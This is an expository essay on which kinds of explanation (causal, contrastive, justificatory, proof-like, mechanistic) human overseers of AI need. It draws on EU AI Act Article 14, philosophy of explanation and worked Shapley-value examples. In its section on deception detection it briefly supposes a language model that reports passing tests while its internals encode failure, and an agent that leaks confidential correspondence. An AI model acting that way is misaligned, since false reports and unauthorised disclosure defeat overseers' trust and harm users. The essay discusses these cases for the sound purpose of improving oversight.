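# Which Kinds of Explanation Human Oversight of AI Requires

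## What human oversight asks of the overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can prevent, change or override what it does. Hospitals, banks, public authorities and AI developers use it as a safeguard, and European Union law will require it for uses that the law classes as high-risk. To do the job, overseers need to understand something about the system. Developers and regulators often promise them "explanations", a word that covers the causes of an output, reasons that would justify it, contrasts with an alternative output, checkable proofs, and accounts of a system's inner workings. Which of these is useful depends on what the overseer is trying to find out.

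It also depends on the system. A predictive model takes a fixed set of facts about a case, called input features, and returns a score or a category. A credit model might take income, existing debts and missed payments and return a probability of default. A tool that reads medical scans takes the brightness of each pixel as an input. A training procedure derives the rule connecting features to output from past cases, and the rule is often too complicated for a person to read.

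A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text a small piece at a time. As it does so, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and pursue a goal over many steps.

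### Overseeing a decision and being a step in it

A person can take part in every decision an AI system produces without overseeing any of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains this by considering what would happen without the person. Someone has a constitutive role if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. Someone has a corrective role, more like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and they can step in to prevent, modify or override them.

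At level 5 of an established scale of automation levels, the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale, this is just one more increment of automation, but it means the computer can act without any response from the human.

Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who has been systematically prepared and is in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An official who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it does not meet this definition, even if the process cannot continue without that approval. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar real case. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending.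 Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

The two roles often fall to the same person. A radiologist who signs a diagnosis decides whether it is issued, and is also the person best placed to notice that the software has gone wrong. Baum and Laux see this as a problem for whoever designs the work, because people who run a process lose some of the critical distance they need to oversee it. The roles also require different information. Someone who must approve every case needs reasons for each decision, while someone who usually lets the system run needs information that makes the bad cases stand out.

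Baum and Laux limit their analysis to systems in operation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers real-time oversight but adds a systemic layer, where for instance developers look for problems across many cases and retrain the system, and a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. This broader account is better for thinking about explanation, because much of what people want explained never appears in a single output.

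### Four conditions, and where explanation comes in

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and work out what a person needs to achieve that. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a working stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. An overseer has self-control if they can choose any of the courses of action open to them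 and follow it through, which becomes hard when the job is so dull that most people's minds would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving other people's interests their due. A racist overseer of the admissions tool might have the other three and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because an overseer on a factory floor and one in an admissions office need to meet each condition to different degrees.

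Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the four conditions each one affects. Explanation falls under "system understandability", their heading for explainable AI, what-if analyses and log files, which affects only epistemic access. Fourteen of the sixteen factors affect epistemic access, including training, domain expertise, exhaustion and time pressure. The list is based on argument rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it need empirical research.

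Overseers also need the authority to change how a system is used. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. As the EDPS recounts, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even a perfect explanation of the algorithm would not have given the group that power.

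The conditions affect one another. The EDPS notes that operators may defer to a system because they feel unqualified to challenge it, so better understanding could plausibly give some of them the confidence to use a power they already have. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, offers some evidence of an effect in the opposite direction, since participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one.

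Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until it warrants stepping in. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. An explanation can improve epistemic access by providing a cue, for instance by revealing that a diagnosis rests on a smudge at the edge of the image, or by clarifying why another cue matters. But an explanation may do neither, and Gaube and colleagues count the limited effectiveness of explainability among the obstacles to good oversight.

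Overseers want this kind of help. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. In the discussion afterwards, one of their main requests was for insight into what the system could do and how it reached its decisions. The workshops did not test whether such insight would have helped them find more of the grading errors.

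### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. The duty falls in the first place on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

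- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system puts out;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

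Sterz and colleagues match these points to their own conditions. Overriding and interrupting require causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting require epistemic access. Their condition of fitting intentions has almost no counterpart in Article 14. They also note that the article covers the system's output but never mentions its input, although an overseer can hardly judge the output without knowing the input.

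The word "explanation" does not occur in Article 14. The closest reference is to interpretation tools, which appear only as an example of what an overseer might take into account. A provider could perhaps comply by supplying good documentation, sensible training material and a clear display, without explaining individual outputs.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act's clause on automation bias, arguing that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address a system's design and context of use as causes of the bias. However, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

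One paragraph of Article 14 fits poorly with the idea that oversight is always a switch. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In Baum and Laux's terms, those two people are gates. The legislators evidently thought that gates could provide oversight if they really check the match.

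As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will apply to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the original date according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It will apply to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

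### Four things an overseer may want to know

"Understanding the system" is too vague a goal to design an explanation for. Overseers have more specific questions, and most of their work involves answering four of them.

| Task | Question | Example of who asks |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Is this output right? | A radiologist reading a scan |
| Contestation | May this decision stand? | A borrower after a refusal |
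| Auditing | How does this system behave in general? | An outside auditor |
| Deception detection | Does it convey what it represents as false? | A laboratory before a release |

Gaube and colleagues work through the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist sees this single output alongside the scan and has medical training to draw on. If the output is wrong, the radiologist can override it, change the report, and warn the people who maintain the software. Conditions for correcting errors are seldom better, but people still fail to correct them. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they had the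 mammograms in front of them.

The borrower is in a much weaker position. A bank has refused their application after its system scored it. They can see the refusal, any reasons given for it, and the facts of their own life, but not the model or the other applicants. They have no power over the system, but they can object, supply a missing fact, and press somebody with authority to reverse the decision, using rights that differ between legal systems. Contestation therefore takes at least two people, one with a grievance and one with causal power. It also raises a different question from the radiologist's, because a prediction of default may be statistically sound and the refusal still illegitimate if the bank relied on something it had no business considering. Leaseurope, the trade body for the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk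 under the AI Act. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, cited by Baum and Laux, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

An auditor looks for patterns and may have no interest in any particular borrower. Some of these patterns are ones nobody has complained about, such as a scoring model that treats one group worse than another by a margin too small to see in any single file. The auditor can choose the inputs, compare thousands of outputs, read logs and documentation and, with enough access, examine the inside of the model. The AI Office is the European Union body that enforces parts of the Act. For systems within its competence, the EU's 2026 amendment allows it to appoint independent outside auditors and to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", but does not specify what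 kind of explanation. Auditors report what they find rather than correcting outputs, and the Office can then fine the company or order it to change the system.

As agents take on more work, everyday oversight increasingly involves the auditor's question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she will learn too late that it has been passing on confidential work. They propose that she set rules and conditions for escalation in advance, later inspect what happened, and revise the rules. To write good rules, she has to know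 how the agent tends to behave, which she can't learn from any one email.

Deception detection needs a more careful definition, because an output can be false without being deceptive, as when a scan reader misses a bleed. Suppose instead that a language model reports that software passed its tests, while its activations encode that the tests failed. The model then conveys something that it represents as false, and an overseer who checks only the wording of the report may not notice. The model's developers are best placed to investigate, because they can stage test situations, read the chain of thought and record activations. When the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, a category in which it includes deception.

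A laboratory that gets a worrying answer can retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's capabilities, not because it had found deceit. The company had also begun testing models before letting its own staff use them as agents. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's safety document for Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour window in which a team ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel. The team found no coherent misaligned goals then, but the most concerning behaviours were found only later.

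## Five kinds of explanation and how they differ

A radiologist, a rejected loan applicant, an auditor and an AI laboratory may want different things when they ask for an explanation. Still, every explanation has something to be explained, something that explains it, and an audience. In AI, the thing to be explained may be a single output, such as one refused loan, or a pattern, such as a tendency to refuse applicants from certain districts. Twentieth-century philosophers of science disagreed about what makes one statement explain another, and whether that depends on the audience.

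### Deriving, predicting and explaining

The modern debate begins with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and facts about the situation. One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then heats up and expands much more than the glass did. The laws of thermal expansion, together with a description of the thermometer and the hot water, logically entail the drop and the rise. Philosophers call this the covering-law account, because the event falls under a law.

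Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the statements that explain it. Those statements must include at least one general law that the derivation needs, must be testable by experiment or observation, and must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong supporting evidence instead of truth, but then an explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

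On this account, explaining and predicting have the same logical structure. The derivation explains the mercury's drop if we already know it happened, and predicts the drop if we work it out beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event. By that standard, "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

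The best-known counterexample involves a flagpole. In the version in Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980), the pole is 100 feet high and casts a shadow 75 feet long. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can use the same law to derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. This derivation is equally valid, but nobody would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. Van Fraassen remarks that the shadow could at most explain how we came to know the height, or how someone might verify it.

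That remark is important for oversight because evidence that an answer is right is different from an explanation of what brought it about. Someone who measures the pole's shadow and knows the sun's angle can catch a false claim about the pole's height without knowing why it was built that high.

A rule can also predict an outcome without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can predict with certainty that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, an auditor might find a rule that predicts every refusal a system makes and still not know what the system is responding to. Salmon argued that the covering-law account leaves out causes, so it misses the fact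 that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

Some explanations would have been useless as predictions. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and few of them do. Van Fraassen points out that a doctor who tells a patient "you have paresis because your syphilis went untreated" has explained the illness, although it would have been unreasonable to expect it beforehand.

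### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen's own proposal, reprinted from the same book as *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, is that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions in different contexts. He identifies a why-question by its topic, which is the fact to be explained; its contrast class, which contains that fact and its alternatives; and its relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants.

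Suppose someone asks why Adam ate the apple. If they mean "rather than the pear", the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. If they mean "rather than refusing it", they want to hear about his motives. Similarly, if someone asks why blood circulates through the body, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but for people who want different kinds of reasons.

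The audience also affects which cause an explanation mentions. Van Fraassen quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a fatal road accident, which a physician might attribute to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but each treats as fixed what another treats as variable. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and thinks the driver would have stopped in time with a clearer view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and thinks better brakes would have been enough.

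Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the flagpole example, so that a shadow explains the height of the object casting it. In his story, a guest complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace. The host says that he built the tower 175 feet high in honour of Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 years old that year, and that the height determines the shadow. A maid later tells the guest that the host chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset, because he had first declared his love there to a woman he afterwards killed.

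Causes still come before effects in the story, because the host wanted a long shadow before he had the tower, and that wish determined the tower's height.

A bigger difficulty is that the account barely restricts what may count as relevant. Van Fraassen allows that a questioner might even be asking about witches' spells, and he relies on a later evaluation to reject bad answers. He was less confident in his account of that evaluation than in the rest of the theory. This is a practical worry for oversight, because an organisation that answers a convenient question instead of the one a borrower asked has still, in a sense, given an explanation.

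The disagreement carried over into research on explainable AI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for a US defence research programme, lists four philosophical conceptions of explanation: as deduction, as causal reasoning about mechanisms, as statistical inference, and as relative to context.

### The five kinds and a refused loan

Five kinds of explanation are worth separating when people oversee AI:

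- A causal explanation is an account of what made an output occur, such that changing it would have changed the output.
- A contrastive explanation is an answer to the question "why this output rather than that one?"
- A justificatory explanation is an account of the reasons that are supposed to make a decision right or acceptable.
- A proof-like explanation is material that lets a person or a program check that an output is correct, at less cost than producing it.
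- A mechanistic explanation is an account of the parts inside a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces its behaviour.

The alternative output in a contrastive explanation is the foil.

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a simple formula. With income and debt in thousands of euros, the score is 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, minus 0.4 if the applicant's postcode is on a flagged list. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a flagged postcode. She scores 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the lender refuses her.

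| Kind | What she would learn |
|---|---|
| Causal | Her income, her debt and the flag together produced a score of 0.1, and a change in any of them would have changed it. |
| Contrastive | The lender refused her rather than approving her because of the flag, without which she would have scored 0.5. |
| Justificatory | The lender believes that too many people who score below 0.5 fail to repay, and considers this a fair reason to refuse them. |
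| Proof-like | With a flag and an income of 40, nobody can score above 0.4 even with no debt, so the formula does require a refusal. |
| Mechanistic | The system weights income and debt, subtracts a penalty for the flag, and compares the total with a threshold. |

In a system this small, anyone who has the formula can work out every line of the table except the justification. Knowing that the figure is "minus 0.4" isn't enough to decide whether a lender may count someone's address against her. In a large neural network, it is also possible to have one of the other kinds of explanation without the rest. An engineer can have every number in the network and still not know which features of a case determined the outcome.

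The proof-like line takes less work to check than the full calculation, since she can confirm the refusal without looking up her debt. But the check shows only that the lender followed its own formula. Arithmetic with these three inputs cannot show whether she would have repaid the loan.

### Different questions rather than degrees of depth

A mechanistic explanation is a kind of causal explanation that describes causes inside the system and how they fit together. It does not rank above the other four as a complete explanation that they simplify. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on the philosopher James Woodward's view of causes as things one could manipulate, and argues that an explanation at one level does not replace an explanation at another. A description of a running program as electrons moving through a processor would be true, but it would hide the regularities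 we wanted to understand, just as an account of the lender's computer chips would not help the applicant.

Several kinds of explanation can be contrastive. The applicant can ask what caused the lender to refuse her rather than approve her. She can also ask the lender to justify refusing her rather than offering a smaller loan. An engineer can ask for a mechanistic explanation of why one part of a network responds to one image and not another.

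Justification and proof concern whether an output is right, whereas causal and mechanistic explanations concern why it occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people speak of "explaining" a decision when they mean justifying it, but that the theories descended from Hempel's were not meant to cover this use. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, shows why the difference matters with an imaginary job applicant, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. If the algorithm counted her gender against her, "because she is female" is a true explanation that Nora understands, but it is not a good reason to reject her. Mueller and colleagues report a similar point from the computer scientist Ed Felten, that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its workings are consistent with a legal or moral code.

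A decision with a bad cause may also be the right one. A lender might refuse someone a loan purely because of her postcode when she could never have afforded the repayments.

A proof shows that the output meets an assumed standard of correctness, such as the lender's formula, whereas a justification may require defending the standard itself.

Some explanations fit the sorting less neatly. Kasirzadeh discusses mathematical explanations that seem to involve no cause at all. For example, a mother cannot share 23 unbreakable stones equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. The proof-like line in the loan table is somewhat similar. It confirms the refusal and also explains why the applicant could not have got the loan by paying off her debt, a fact that no event caused. A single piece of text can therefore do two of the five jobs.

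### Other ways of sorting explanations

Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what a person would change in response to them. Diagnostic explanations identify what in a model contributed to a particular output, and expectation explanations describe regularities in the model's behaviour. Both are causal or mechanistic. Role explanations are justificatory, but they defend using the system as a whole in its social setting rather than one decision. Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person. This is harder to accept as a separate kind, because explanations of the other three kinds can also be more or less understandable.

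Yao also proposes calling many current explainable-AI methods "diagnostics", and compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane before a crash. Investigators start from that record, but also look into the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommend changes.

People who design explanations for users often sort them by the user's question: why, why not, how, how-to or what else. "Why" questions are about the causes of an output. "Why not" questions are contrastive, with the output the user expected as the foil. "How" questions are about how the system works in general. "How-to" questions are about what change to the input would produce a different output, so they call for a counterfactual explanation. "What else" questions are about similar cases that the system treated in the same way. The list is useful for designing an interface,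 but it omits the questions of whether the output is correct and whether anyone had the right to produce it.

The first kind of explanation in Bryson's *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* covers what people did to build, sell and operate the system, because people are the ones the law can hold accountable. The next two concern inputs and outputs. Investigators can vary the inputs to see what changes the result, or they can consult logs. Two more concern how the system works, which developers can make easier to understand by building it from readable rules or approximating it with a simpler model. The kind she calls useless is "deep explanation", an account of what every weight (a number learned in training) does in a neural network. She compares the task to auditing a bank, where auditors ask for the accounts, not a map of the employees' synapses.

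She is surely right that a list of weights would not help anyone decide who is liable for a bad loan. The comparison is weaker where an overseer has reason to distrust the accounts. A mechanistic explanation can also describe larger parts of a model and what they do, instead of listing individual weights.

Kasirzadeh also counts six kinds, and goes further back into a system's development than most accounts do. Three relate the features of a case to its output, through correlations, causes or comparable examples. The other three concern the system's design: the data developers trained it on, the features they chose to represent people with, and the mathematics of the learning procedure. Nora might have got the job if the developers had chosen differently, so most of these design choices are among the causes of her rejection. Feature-based methods can easily miss them because they start from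 the features the developers had already chosen.

According to Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute sorts explanations by subject: a decision's rationale, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. An organisation could use this list to check what to disclose, but one subject can cover several of the five kinds of explanation. For example, an explanation of fairness might give the causes of a disparity or a defence of it.

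None of these lists has a separate category for material that helps someone check an individual output. Philosophers would have a reason to leave it out, since a flagpole's shadow lets us check the pole's height without explaining it. Calling such material an explanation stretches the word, but a person whose task is to correct errors may find a good check more useful than the whole causal history of the answer.

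### Faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and convincing if its audience accepts it. The lender could tell the applicant that her debt was too high, and she would probably believe it, because she owes 10,000 euros and lenders care about debt. But if she had owed nothing, she would have scored 0.4 and the lender would still have refused her. The faithful explanation, that the lender refused her because of a list of postcodes, might seem absurd to her.

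Someone would have to set the debt to zero and run the formula again to find the problem, because asking her which explanation she found more satisfying would not reveal it.

Mittelstadt separates the causal validity of an explanation from its meaningfulness, or how well it conveys relevant information to its audience. A complete and accurate list of causes can be so complex that the recipient learns nothing from it. Yao likewise holds that we can assess the truth of an explanation separately from the understanding it produces. Yao's example is physics teaching, which starts with Newton because his simpler, less accurate picture is easier to grasp. Such simplification is often harmless for an overseer too, provided it doesn't leave out what they are looking for.

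Faithfulness also differs from fidelity, which researchers measure when a simple model stands in for a complicated one. In Mittelstadt's account, the simple model has high fidelity if it closely reproduces the complicated model's predictions, including its errors. Suppose nearly everyone in the flagged postcodes has a low income. A simple model that used only income might reproduce almost all of the lender's decisions, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the postcode flag.

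Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses heatmaps, which highlight the areas of an image that mattered most to a system's output. He accepts that they accurately show part of the system's behaviour. But a viewer who sees a highlighted shovel tends to conclude that the system recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to a colour, a shape or some more complex combination of features.

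Faithfulness matters most directly for claims about what produced an output. A justification can be sound even if nobody had it in mind at the time, as when a lender's lawyer later finds a good reason for a refusal. It becomes unfaithful if the lender claims that this reason led to the refusal. A proof does not need to be faithful. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun confirm that the pole is 100 feet high, whether the person who said so had measured it, looked it up or guessed.

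## Causal explanations: what made a system produce an output

A convincing claim about what produced an output can still be false, so an overseer needs a way to test it. The obvious test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. This is easy for a credit model with three inputs but much harder for a language model, where the cause could be any phrase in a long conversation.

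### Causes as things one could change

A drop in a barometer's reading often precedes a storm, but changing the reading would not cause one, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses this example to argue that an explanation must name something that would change the outcome if we could manipulate it. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) defines causation this way: C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values.

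An intervention on C to test whether it causes E must meet three conditions. It must be the whole reason C changes, it must affect E only through C, and it must not coincide with another cause of E. If an engineer lowers an applicant's debt figure while a colleague deletes the postcode flag, the engineer can't tell from the new score which change mattered. Woodward accepts that these conditions already use the idea of a cause, so they can't explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. On this view, testing one causal claim always requires assuming others.

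A good explanation answers what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions. Physicists can calculate the electric field around a straight charged wire from its charge and the distance to it. The same method shows how the field would change if they bent the wire into a circle, and that the field is the same whether the wire is copper or iron. Salmon's example of explaining a man's failure to get pregnant by his taking birth control pills fails this test, since he would not get pregnant without them either.

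Most such relationships hold only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. The hypothetical lender's formula subtracts 0.03 from the score for every extra thousand euros of debt, however large the debt. But in a neural network, extra debt might lower the score in one range and make no difference in another, so an explanation should specify the range it covers.

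AI systems suit this account unusually well because an engineer can rerun a credit model with one number changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with last winter's weather.

The test gives odd answers when an output has more causes than it needs. The loan applicant with the flagged postcode owes 10,000 euros and scores 0.1 when she needs 0.5. If she owed 11,000 instead, deleting the flag would raise her score only to 0.47, and clearing the debt only to 0.40. The lender could truthfully tell her that the flag made no difference to the refusal, and that the debt made none either, although with neither she would have scored 0.8. Woodward's paper explains general patterns rather than single events, partly to avoid cases like this one. Explaining the score instead of the refusal also avoids the problem, because both inputs changed the score.

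### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution does this by scoring how much each input contributed. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, as approximating a complicated model around a single case with a simple, readable function. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. For the lender, LIME would return roughly the lender's own weights, but for a neural network it would return weights that hold only for similar cases.

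SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a 1953 proposal in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Calculating them requires a comparison case. An average applicant might earn 45,000 euros, owe 8,000 and have no flag, for a score of 0.9 − 0.24 = 0.66. The refused applicant scored 0.10, so SHAP divides a gap of −0.56 among income, debt and the flag.

| Input | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Contribution |
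|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 45 | 40 | 0.02 × (−5) = −0.10 |
| Debt (thousands) | 8 | 10 | −0.03 × 2 = −0.06 |
| Postcode flag | No | Yes | −0.40 |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.10 | −0.56 |

We get these numbers by starting with the average applicant, switching the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and recording how much the score changes at each step. The order doesn't matter here because the lender's formula adds up separate terms.

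Order does matter when inputs interact. Suppose the lender applied the 0.4 penalty only to flagged applicants who owe more than 9,000 euros. If we switch the flag first, nothing happens, and the later switch from 8,000 to 10,000 of debt costs 0.46. If we switch the debt first, it costs 0.06, and the flag then costs 0.40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so the flag gets −0.20 and the debt −0.26. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the general formula for the contribution of input i out of n inputs:

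φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs. Here g(T) is how far the score moves when we switch the inputs in T, so the numerator is how much switching i adds. C(n − 1, |T|) counts the sets of the same size as T, and dividing by it gives every order equal weight. The contributions add up to the whole gap. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so SHAP approximates the contributions.

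Shapley values are easy to misread, as the interacting version of the formula shows. Without the flag, the applicant would score 0.5 and get the loan. Someone who sees −0.20 beside the flag might instead expect her to score 0.3 without it and still be refused. The −0.20 is an average over several interventions, some of which start from a person with much less debt than she has.

### What the numbers claim

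The comparison case matters just as much, so an attribution needs to state its baseline. If the lender compared her only with other flagged applicants, the flag's contribution would be zero, because they all have it. That number would be correct, but an auditor looking for postcode discrimination would learn nothing from it.

Developers often average over many past applicants instead of choosing a single one. To work out what her income contributes, the software must then fill in the inputs it has not yet switched. The marginal method draws them from all applicants, while the conditional method draws them only from applicants who share the values already switched, such as people who also earn 40,000 euros.

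Janzing and colleagues use a simple example to show why the choice of method matters. A program has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first while ignoring the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional method gives each input half the credit, 0.25, because knowing the second input is enough to predict the first. The marginal method gives the second input no credit. Changing the second input never changes the output, so on Woodward's definition only the marginal method gives a causal answer. SHAP's inventors had justified their package with the conditional method and used the marginal method as an approximation, but by this argument the marginal method was the better choice.

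*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over indirect influence, in which some researchers welcome attributions to inputs that the model does not use. An auditor, for example, might want to know whether a lender's scores track ethnicity through postcodes even if ethnicity never enters the formula. That is reasonable, but such a link is a fact about correlations among applicants, and calling it a cause of the score invites confusion. The marginal method, however, can combine inputs that never occur together, such as a tiny income and a vast mortgage, and a model may behave strangely on cases unlike any in its training data. A variant in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also counts effects that one feature has through another, so it relies on knowledge of how the features affect one another.

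Even the marginal numbers describe only the model. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real characteristics from the figures entered into the program, and make causal claims only about the figures. Entering zero for the applicant's debt would add 0.3 to her score. But if she really paid off 10,000 euros, she might have to sell the car she drives to work, which could lower her income. Similarly, the −0.40 for her district doesn't mean that living there makes people less likely to repay. In medicine, cause and effect often run in opposite directions in the world and in the software. A bleed in the brain causes the bright patch on a scan, and the bright patch causes the software to report a bleed.

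### Whether people learn a model's behaviour from attributions

A faithful attribution helps an overseer only if they learn something from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI system that sorted jagged curves into two classes. Every curve had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) in one short stretch, among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that decided the class, but participants still had to work out what to look for there. They predicted the system's decision for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it.

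Baer and colleagues showed one group heatmaps that fully covered the correct stretch. For the other groups, they shifted the heatmaps sideways to reduce the overlap to 85%, 70% or 55%.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The experiment did not establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% overlap was real. Below that, the heatmaps were close to useless, and lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Attribution researchers routinely treat a higher faithfulness score as an improvement, but some of these improvements may not matter to any user.

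Performance varied widely among the 51 participants with perfect heatmaps. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the pattern the system was detecting, though patterns in abstract curves are hard to put into words. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps.

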